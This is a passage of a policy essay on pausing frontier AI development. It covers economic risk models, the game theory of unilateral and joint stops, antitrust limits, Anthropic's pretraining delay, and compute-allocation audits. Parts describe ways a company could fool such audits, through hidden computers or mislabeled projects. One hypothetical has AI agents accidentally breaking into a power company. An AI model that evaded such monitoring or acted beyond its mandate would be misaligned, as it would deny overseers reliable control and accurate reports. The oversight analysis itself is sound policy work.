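where g is the growth AI brings each year, δ is the yearly risk of extinction it brings, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of an average person's spending. In the United States v is about 6, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and spend about $40,000. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, g/δ is 10 and they should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, g/δ is 5 and they should stop at once.

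As people get richer, v rises, and at some point they should stop running the AI. When they should stop depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. At a yearly risk of 1%, people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk. Jones made up both yearly risks to show how the model behaves.

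A second model has a single risk, taken once, in exchange for permanently faster growth. These are the highest risks of extinction that people should accept:

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Growth rises to 10% and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make so much difference because a death avoided by medicine offsets a death caused by AI one for one, while a very rich person gets little from more money. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 7% if γ is 2 and AI does nothing for health.

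Jones asks whether to use AI at all, but his equations can also measure the harm of a delay. With γ at 2, waiting a year for 10% growth is as bad as a 0.2% chance of extinction. If AI would also halve death rates, the figure is about 0.6%. Judging by both results and the count of deaths, the D of 1 in the first example seems slightly high for a one-year pause. A D of 5 would make sense only for a pause of many years or one that might never end.

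Jones leaves out the main reason for pausing, that the risk might fall in the meantime, but acknowledges that it may be best to wait until it does. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended Jones's model to cover pauses. In 2025 Houlden found an error in the code and reported that the corrected version made pausing the best choice in some cases.

### Bostrom's case for moving fairly quickly

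Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy if the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

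(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it has little bearing on a temporary pause. Bostrom's timing model is more relevant because it weighs the gradual reduction in the risk of launching, as safety work continues, against the deaths from other causes in the meantime. When the risk starts low, launching as soon as possible is usually best. When it starts higher, a delay is worthwhile, typically of less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety progress is fairly slow, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the best delay, because the centuries of extra life then count for less.

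The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone the same constant risk of dying before superintelligence arrives. To match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, 2.5% of people would have to die every year, more than three times the actual share.

Bostrom concludes that, for many settings of the model, developers should move quickly until they have the capability and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. So even someone who accepts very high risks could still favor a late pause.

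### The fear that a halt becomes permanent

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause now would probably mean that nobody ever builds superintelligence. On this view AI advances because chips keep improving and because investors keep putting in more money. Investment depends on momentum, and once a pause had broken it, restarting would be difficult. Only the slow improvement of chips would be left. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, since "if no one builds it, everyone dies".

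Grace doubts that a halt would last. A later society could decide for itself to start again, so she suggests that people who would sacrifice a lot to avoid a halt must think today's society is far more capable of acting than any later one. Some of the strongest supporters of a halt want to start again eventually. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who want a global ban, write that it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* they say the real choice is between rushing and taking the time to do the job properly, not between now and never.

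Grace has the stronger argument about permanence. Investors largely abandoned AI in the 1970s and again around 1990, and came back both times. Better chips would also make it cheaper each year to repeat today's training runs. But wolajacy's objection to a pause doesn't depend on the halt lasting forever. In the example with q at 30%, continuing becomes better once D passes 2.6. If AI would halve death rates, each year of delay adds about 0.6 points to D, so a one-year pause that turned into a slump of four or five years would be a mistake, unless the extra years also made AI safer.

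The loss from a permanent halt depends on what people expect from AI. In the example, a successful pause loses 13 points, 12 from risk and 1 from delay. With Bostrom's life expectancies, a permanent halt would lose 97, so a 2% chance that the pause never ended would be enough to make continuing the better choice. With Jones's 10% growth, halved death rates and a γ of 2, a permanent halt would lose 29 points, and the chance would have to be 10%. With the growth alone, it would lose only 4.9, less than the risk of resuming, so people who expected nothing more from AI should hope that the halt lasts.

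Wolajacy and Grace could therefore agree on the chance of a permanent halt and still disagree about whether to pause. A company or government can lower that chance by setting out in advance when and how the pause will end.

### Spending the computing power differently

The rule compares a pause with carrying on unchanged, but a developer could also, for example, move computing power from customers to safety research. In the model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, this cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51% and a 25% chance to 14%, roughly halving the cumulative hazard in both cases.

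The result depends on several assumptions, many of which Gan took from the AI Futures Project's example:

- The period from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts lasts 18 months at full speed, and computing power doubles every six months.
- The developer starts with 50% of its computing power on capabilities, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. Customers can lose up to 11.5% of the service they would have received during those 18 months, about two months' worth. At a constant rate, that would pay for a safety share of almost 15%, though it works better to spend more of it early.
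- A 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan uses this guess to work out how productive safety research is. It implies that each month of ordinary safety work reduces all later danger by about 8%.
- Half of that safety progress would happen without any computing power set aside for it. In the main case, what researchers learn never goes out of date and doesn't speed up capabilities.
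- The danger ends once AI surpasses the experts.
- There is one developer, and a regulator can see and enforce how it uses its computers.

The model's results depend mostly on the third assumption, which is the AI Futures Project's guess that time for safety research would be very effective. If that guess is too optimistic, so are the 51% and 14% figures.

Even so, Gan's option is a serious competitor to a pause. If it halved the danger in the invented example, continuing would carry a risk of about 11%, less than the 13-point loss from a successful pause. Rivals would gain no ground, because capabilities would arrive on the same dates. A developer could also move computing power to safety during a pause, which would lower P. Gan also finds that where at least 64% of computing power goes to research, it is cheaper to take the extra safety computing from capabilities research than from customers.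 According to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, so it may be above that threshold.

Gan's model also helps to show when a pause should come. Half of the danger comes from having a model in use and builds up every month. The other half comes from training a stronger model and depends on how far capability rises, not how long that takes. A pause therefore prolongs the first kind of danger while safety research reduces both. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, finds that a pause at the start adds little danger because the models are still weak. At the end of the full-speed path, a month at that level of danger would carry a roughly 70% chance of catastrophe. Pausing then would remove the danger from training, but would still be far more dangerous than pausing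 early. This is a problem for Bostrom's late pause, unless the developer can keep its strongest model switched off or very tightly contained.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the decision as a one-time choice. *AI pause: the case for ASAP* argues that pausing now would greatly increase the chance of pausing again later, because the machinery for a pause is easier to use once it has been built. A first pause that fails the rule by a point might therefore still be worthwhile as practice for a more important one. A botched pause, however, could make governments reluctant to try again.

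The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. People who are old or seriously ill have the most to lose from a delay, and poor people gain the most from growth. With γ at 2 in Jones's simple model, someone who spends half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual spending, while someone who spends twice the average values it at 13 times theirs. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, the poorer person should want to continue and the richer one should want to stop immediately. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to people who are worse off makes it right to launch sooner. But this assumes that the benefits reach them, and the rule doesn't require the company that builds the AI to share its gains.

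Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. Including future generations usually strengthens the case for care, since extinction would also prevent every later life, while a year's delay would hardly matter over thousands of years. It also makes a permanent halt look worse. But Jones found that if AI permanently lengthens lives, later generations benefit too, and giving them more weight can justify a risk of extinction above 90%. Many people would take that as a reason to doubt the method. Jones counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and notes that many people feel otherwise.

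Bostrom says the calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers one element of a complicated question and does not give the position he would endorse all things considered. He was replying to a critic on LessWrong who complained that the paper assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems and would lend support to speeding up.

The surgery comparison is weakest on consent, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Häggström, who was 58 when he responded to Bostrom's paper, is old enough to gain a good deal from faster medical progress, but he calls speeding up "abhorrent" and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. The people racing to build AI may also judge the risk differently from everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble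 for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks.

Many people also believe there are limits to the risk anyone may impose on others, however large the expected benefit. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably save the patient's life. Societies let people impose small risks on one another, for example by driving, but they regulate those risks and compensate the victims, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate. On this view, killing people with a dangerous product is also worse than failing to save them from disease, so the two kinds of death shouldn't be added together. Someone who thought no company may impose more than a 1% risk of extinction would reject both options in the example, because even a successful pause leaves a risk of 12%. They would want development to remain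 paused until the risk was below 1%, and would have to accept that some of the 62 million people who die each year might have lived if development had continued.

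## Acting alone, on conditions or together

The worked decision assumed a fixed chance that a rival takes over, but the leader can influence that chance by how it stops. A company or country can stop regardless of what others do, stop for a limited time and resume if nobody follows, or promise to stop once others agree. People often argue about one of these options while picturing another. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter keeps describing a pause that covers both America and China, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused.

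### When stopping is a dilemma

Suppose two companies each have to decide whether to stop. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them, and higher numbers are better.

| This company | Its rival | Payoff in a dilemma | Payoff with mutual assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 3 | 3 |
| Continues | Stops | 4 | 2 |
| Continues | Continues | 1 | 1 |
| Stops | Continues | 0 | 0 |

The games differ only in what a company gets by continuing when its rival stops. If the company cares most about winning, it gets 4, and continuing is better whatever the rival does. Both companies then continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the company fears a dangerous model more than it wants to win, it gets only 2 and would rather stop along with its rival. It still doesn't want to stop alone, so it needs assurance that the rival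 will stop too. With these payoffs, it should stop if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do so.

An agreement to stop together can work in either game, but in a dilemma each company will be tempted to cheat after signing. Suppose the rival discovers the cheating with probability d and resumes scaling, leaving both with a payoff of 1. Cheating is worth 4 − 3d on average, which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement if d is above one-third. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation, as long as they catch enough of them before the cheating company has won.

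With a limited stop, a company loses less if it guesses wrong about its rival. In the assurance game, if a company that resumes after nobody follows gets a payoff of 0.8 instead of 0, it should try stopping even if the rival has only a 17% chance of joining.

People who would stop regardless reject these payoffs. Some think it is wrong to build something that might kill everyone, whatever rivals do. Others think stopping alone is better than racing, because a race with one fewer leading company is slower and gives everyone more time.

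### The argument over stopping alone

Scott Alexander coined the name SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", for a position he opposes. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. By that definition, SURA's supporters think companies worried about AI must stop, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others to race on. They also think worried employees should resign, even from safety teams and even if their company is better than its competitors. Alexander says they have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

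Alexander calls a global pause Plan A. His fallback, Plan C, is for safety-minded companies to use their lead to work on alignment at the last moment. He thinks Plan A will probably fail and that much of humanity's hope lies in Plan C, but companies that paused now would lose the lead it requires. Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety* that a lead matters, because extra monitoring and delays cost money, and a company can afford them only if it is ahead and has some market power. He argues that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, which makes waiting to pause look safer. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

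Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied that Alexander was attacking a weak version of the idea. In the limited pause Irving defends, a company moves its staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. It first defines the pause to fit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and later works with others to improve the definition. If nobody else pauses, the company resumes training.

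Irving argues that making a promise to pause conditional on others pausing doesn't make it easier to get from a company, even though the company wouldn't have to do anything until they acted. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's point that much of the hope lies in scenarios without a global pause, and calls it Alexander's best argument. But he doubts that calls to stop do much harm in those scenarios. He expects reasonable calls to help even if the race continues, though he isn't certain. He writes that the world as a whole should pursue a global pause and prepare for its failure, but that not every person or group has to do both.

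Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that it amounts to the same thing as crude nationalism about AI, which holds that we are the good guys and so should get there first. He also argues that it conflicts with Alexander's earlier writing, which recommended methods, such as honest debate, that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Racing works equally well for any company that believes in its own goodness. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in all of this.

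*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his second choice, after a global pause, is for the most safety-minded companies to arrange a pause among themselves. He accepts that they might fail. But he compares stopping alone to Ukraine surrendering because war is evil, or to a country giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace answers with analogies in which joining the race is itself the danger. In one, a militia plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. Pace doubts that the government should reward the militia.

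### Which arguments hold up

Alexander is right about SURA as he defines it, because a company that stops with no plan for what to do if the race continues is relying entirely on others to stop too. But his argument applies much less to a limited pause, which uses up only part of the company's lead. The company would also spend the pause on alignment, as it would under Plan C, though with weaker models to study.

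The lead may also be too small for Plan C to work. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead to use. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is only slightly more encouraging. A short lead is also bad for a long solitary stop, since rivals would soon pass the company that stopped, and it best suits a trial of a few weeks.

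A trial also has to slow a company down enough for rivals to take it seriously. A competitor would learn little about the company's willingness to stop from a pretraining delay that sets it back only a few days. Halting capabilities research as well would be a much stronger signal, but would shrink the company's lead faster.

Anthropic's policy supports Irving's doubts about conditional promises. Its promises of delay depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, and so far they have not led to a halt. Irving's plan also requires a judgment about competitors, but only after the company has stopped. The company could make that judgment easier by announcing a date on which it will resume unless named competitors have taken specified steps.

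The history of AI companies supports Buterin. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google in 2015, several of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic because they wanted a more careful company, and Musk started xAI in 2023 after calling for a pause. Each group thought it would be safer than the others, but together they made the race faster. This is a good argument against starting another such company. It is weaker as advice to an existing company, because its rivals would remain if it shut down.

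The analogies mostly assume their conclusions. A company that keeps scaling may risk destroying the world, unlike a country that keeps fighting an invader. Pace's militia is plainly as dangerous as the cartels, but whether a careful developer is as dangerous as a careless one is the point in dispute. People who think careful companies can substantially reduce the risk should prefer a short trial that ends automatically, and those who think nobody can control the next models should prefer to stop regardless.

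### A joint pause after a dangerous test result

Researchers had worked out a way for companies to stop together well before this dispute. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, a paper from GovAI, propose a scheme in which one company's alarming test result leads all of them to pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test every frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons.
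2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, and stops developing and releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result from the developer, a public announcement or a third party. They then pause work on their own similar models in the same way.
4. The first developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer. An outside body oversees the investigation.
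5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest that this could be stricter than the danger threshold, with harder and more varied tests.

The scheme goes beyond a ban on releases, and its pauses end when the problem is under control. But Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a result has to be and which models count as "similar". Rivals could argue for weeks about whether a different training method makes their model dissimilar. A leading company could also raise a false alarm to hold back its competitors, and a company that has fallen behind might want one so it can catch up.

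They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to make companies comply.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer | Money and prestige may matter more than public pressure |
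| Contract between developers | An outside auditor | The other developers, through financial penalties | Developers together | May break competition law, and a company can pay the penalty and continue |
| Shared auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | Companies may not trust one auditor with so much power |
| Legal requirement | An approved auditor | A regulator, with fines | The regulator, advised by the auditor | Takes time to pass, and companies may lobby to weaken it |

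Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor is the best compromise between what would work and what companies might accept, and they eventually want a legal requirement. In 2023 they thought only ARC Evals, which has since become METR, could do the job. METR now has access to Anthropic's internal data, but no agreement lets it tell competitors to stop.

The Hugging Face attack would have been a natural trigger, especially if the tests had covered models' behavior as well as their abilities. Amodei has since written that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and that similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The third step follows that reasoning. In biology, however, the same scheme could easily have been too strict. If the doubts that led Anthropic and OpenAI to add safeguards in 2025 had counted as a failed test, the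 whole industry might have stopped when filters would have been enough.

Alaga and Schuett answered worries about China by arguing that Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models because they feared the Communist Party's reaction. That argument is now outdated. Chinese developers are months behind and publish the weights of many of their best models, so they couldn't meet the scheme's requirement to restrict access to those models after an alarm.

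### Why competitors can't simply agree to stop

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Violations can be crimes, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. Good intentions alone are not a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition and that the society could not defend its ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

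European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that "limit or control" technical development among those it forbids. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The law exempts agreements that benefit consumers enough, but AI companies would have to show that theirs qualified.

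None of this stops a company from slowing down on its own. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could make independent commitments without discussing them, tell each other about dangerous abilities without mentioning plans to pause, and pass warnings through an auditor. They also advise against punishing companies that don't take part. These precautions help, but an auditor doesn't protect companies that use it to reach an agreement.

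Even a public offer to stop if others do carries some legal risk. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to signal that it would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. An offer to pause a dangerous training run is much easier to defend than an offer to raise prices, but company lawyers will notice the resemblance. Irving's pause carries less of this risk if the company sets the terms alone and stops first.

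Governments could remove most of this antitrust risk. Companies can already lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because American courts protect joint petitions to the government. The Justice Department can say in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular arrangement. Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can also have officials draw up a voluntary agreement with competing companies, which gives them a defense against antitrust claims for actions they take under it. The president would first have to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. The government used this power for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

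By early December, no government was known to have offered antitrust protection for a joint pause. The accord that Trump and the companies signed in September covers monitoring and audits, and a president can't suspend the Sherman Act by signing an accord. A lawsuit already accuses four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down.

### A pledge by researchers

Researchers could try to stop capabilities work together without their employers. Under one proposal from 2026, each would pledge to stop for a set number of months if enough colleagues at all the frontier companies did the same. They could take leave, walk out, or stay at work but do only safety research. A survey would first establish what conditions people might accept, and a website would then count the pledges. The idea draws on biologists' agreement to halt work toward mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary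 biological molecules.

The pledge treats the problem as one of assurance, since nobody has to act until there are enough others. It would also reveal more than an open letter does, because signing it means accepting a possible personal cost. But it has several weak points:

- The website would hide company names to protect signatories. A researcher at OpenAI could see that 98 people at "Organization B" had signed, but not whether they worked at Google or DeepSeek.
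- Someone has to confirm that signatories really work at these companies without revealing their identities to their employers.
- Foreign researchers on H-1B visas who lose their jobs have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China could face trouble with the government.
- A walkout matters less as AI takes over more of the research, and a long one would fail unless people at the companies just behind the leaders joined in.

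The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, which only asked the government for ways to slow down, suggest that pledges might be spread unevenly across companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. Of those who signed, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere. If pledges followed the same pattern, a walkout would most hurt Anthropic, the company most open to slowing down, and barely affect SpaceX or China. Requiring a large number of pledges at every company before anyone walked out would prevent this, but that condition would probably never be met.

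### How rivals answered Amodei

The leaders of three competitors endorsed Amodei's first essay within nine hours of its publication on September 12 (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and in an interview released the same day said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more reserved, writing that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct".

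Meta was not among them. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, it had not endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* as a company, though it later signed the White House accord.

These endorsements don't show which game the companies are in, because in both games everyone prefers a joint stop to a race and could sincerely agree with Amodei. The games differ in whether a company would continue if its rivals stopped, and none of the three leaders said their company would stop too. OpenAI offers the best evidence of restraint, though it paused only after its own accident. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reported.

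That night David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Each company could have slowed down on its own without breaking competition law, but agreeing with the other on how much to slow would have broken it.

After Amodei's second essay, on November 30, OpenAI proposed shared limits on capabilities but did not match Anthropic's delay to pretraining. As of December 5, Google, Meta and SpaceX were not known to have announced a delay either. Five days is a short time for a company to change its training plans, so this is only weak evidence that no other company will delay.

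### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

A long American pause would need China to slow down too. During President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, the two governments took a first step by agreeing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials had met in New York beforehand to discuss sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats.

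The US and Chinese governments published almost identical accounts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The White House called the technology "Super Intelligence" and said the next round of talks would take place "by November", while China's State Council wrote "AI" and "in November". Neither account defines an incident or sets a deadline for governments to report one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

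The hotline is useful for preventing misunderstandings. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Washington could explain that it was an accident before Beijing decided it was an attack. The two governments could also send each other the kind of warning that developers exchange under the GovAI scheme, although reporting a dangerous ability also tells a rival that it is possible. The hotline doesn't commit either country to slow down, and it gives neither a way to check what the other is doing.

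A hotline between governments is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense ministers, and China declined. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear weapons systems in 1972.

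## Running a slowdown and deciding when to resume

A single company can slow down without waiting for a treaty. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until January. It is also moving staff to safety work and trying out a 14-day waiting period.

### What Anthropic stopped and what it continued

StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as writing that the next generation would need "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic would use the delay mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Unlike OpenAI's pause in August, the decision was not a response to an accident.

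Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in the preceding months, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were about to follow. The first group moved indefinitely. If the second group does too, the transfers could slow capabilities research for much longer than the six-week delay.

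The waiting period applies to each model that "advances the frontier", and Anthropic itself decides which models qualify.

The company continued its other capabilities research, its sales and its staff's use of older models. It had separately restricted some newer models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that catch misuse. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson's article conflates these restrictions with the six-week delay, and the headline of Nolan's article describes the delay as a pause on release, although the delayed model did not exist yet.

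Amodei's announcement of the delay does not give a test for ending it. Anthropic will wait longer if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, but it has not said what would satisfy it. The framework on pace that it has promised by January 15 could provide a test, though pretraining may have started by then.

### How critics judged the delay

Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Häggström was far harsher about the 14-day wait. He assumed that Anthropic would train six more generations of models before losing control of them, and that all progress would stop during each wait. The waits would then delay the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Even that overstates the delay, since research continues during a wait. By the same calculation, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add 12 to 18 months, so Häggström's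 argument supports a longer wait as much as it supports stopping altogether.

Amodei hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's practices, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's idea of the top is "woefully inadequate" and that, by staying in the lead, the company also pushes everyone else to build more powerful AI.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and needed its chips for the later stages of training anyway, which would make the delay an ordinary gap in its schedule. Another reader replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on such a public deception. That is plausible if staff know the delay is fake, but they might honestly disagree about when the next run would otherwise have started. Outsiders can't tell whether the delay was genuine without seeing how Anthropic uses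 its chips.

### Checking where the computing power goes

Larsen and Dean have designed a reporting system that would let outsiders see this, called verified compute allocation disclosures.

1. **Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips: who started it, when, on which type of chip and for how many hours. For a research job it also keeps the code and datasets, and notes which other jobs and AI agents the job started. When a model is running, the company records which model it is, how much text it processes and whether any of that text will later feed into training.
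2. **Classification.** The company converts different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the company estimates how many chips are idle.
3. **Audit.** An outside auditor checks the records. Lifland divides this into two tasks, confirming that the jobs the auditor can see are what the company says they are, and making sure there are no other computers out of sight.
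4. **Publication.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the share of computing power going to each use. It also publishes its methods, its likely error, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it says are not capabilities work.

In one of Larsen and Dean's illustrations, a slowdown cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, with 51% going to customers. Reports of these shares would largely settle the question about Anthropic's delay, because the capabilities share would hardly have changed if the company had simply moved its chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

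The random sample makes large-scale mislabeling risky. The chance that a sample of n projects includes at least one mislabeled one is

1 − (1 − h)^n

where h is the mislabeled share of the computing power from which the company draws its sample. If h is 10%, a sample of 30 would include such a project 96% of the time. If h is 2%, it would do so only 45% of the time, but over six reports with fresh samples the chance rises to 97%. Readers also have to recognize a mislabeled project from its description, and a company could write the description to prevent that.

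A company could cheat more thoroughly by using hidden computers or outside firms. Executives could also lie, and staff could hide work from them. Companies that promise certain customers not to store their data would have no transcripts of those customers' use, so it would be harder to tell whether a supposed customer was secretly doing research for the company. Larsen and Dean concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it. They therefore propose further audit measures and want the reports to appear where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety frameworks that California requires and later in financial filings.

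Lifland argues that almost any limit short of switching off the chips requires records like these. Even to verify Anthropic's 14-day wait, an auditor would have to confirm that no research job inside the company uses the new model. By early December, no frontier developer was known to publish such disclosures.

### What the evaluators inside Anthropic can see

In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down. On October 15, Anthropic began giving METR staff access much like an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives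 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can make METR remove confidential information. For its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. Readers therefore knew that most of the best evidence was missing, which is much better than not knowing, but they still couldn't check the conclusions.

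A month before the six arrived, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Like Karpf, Gyges pointed out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, but also argued that METR has too few people and too little independence. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research center where it works also hosts some of those employees. Gyges noted that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares, which removes a financial conflict but not those that come from friendships.

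These objections are strongest when METR has to judge whether Anthropic is safe, because that takes a lot of work and judgment. Checking the delay would be much easier. Six people with access to internal tools could probably find out whether a large pretraining run had started, when the company had originally planned it, and whether the reassigned staff were really doing safety work. They might even do so without revealing research secrets. But neither Anthropic nor METR is known to have said that the evaluators will check the delay and report on it.

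### Conditions for resuming

A fixed date is the simplest condition for resuming. Everyone can see when it arrives, and a company can accept it without fearing that the pause will become permanent. But the date arrives whether or not anyone has made progress. The 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and the risks might have been no lower after that time.

Resuming only after a safety result ties a pause to its purpose. Under the shared limits that OpenAI favors, a company would not cross each limit until it reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested that one measure for the limits could be pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower loss generally means a stronger model. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for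 pacing the frontier*, though he also sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still use it to make its models far better at hacking or research. The safety milestone could also be so easy that companies pass it without becoming much safer, or so hard that they rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

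Security is easier to test, because a company can hire people to try to steal the weights, though securing the weights doesn't make the model itself trustworthy. Even if ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and hired attackers are weaker than a determined state. A company that waited until it could stop every state might never resume, since RAND judged that level of security currently impossible.

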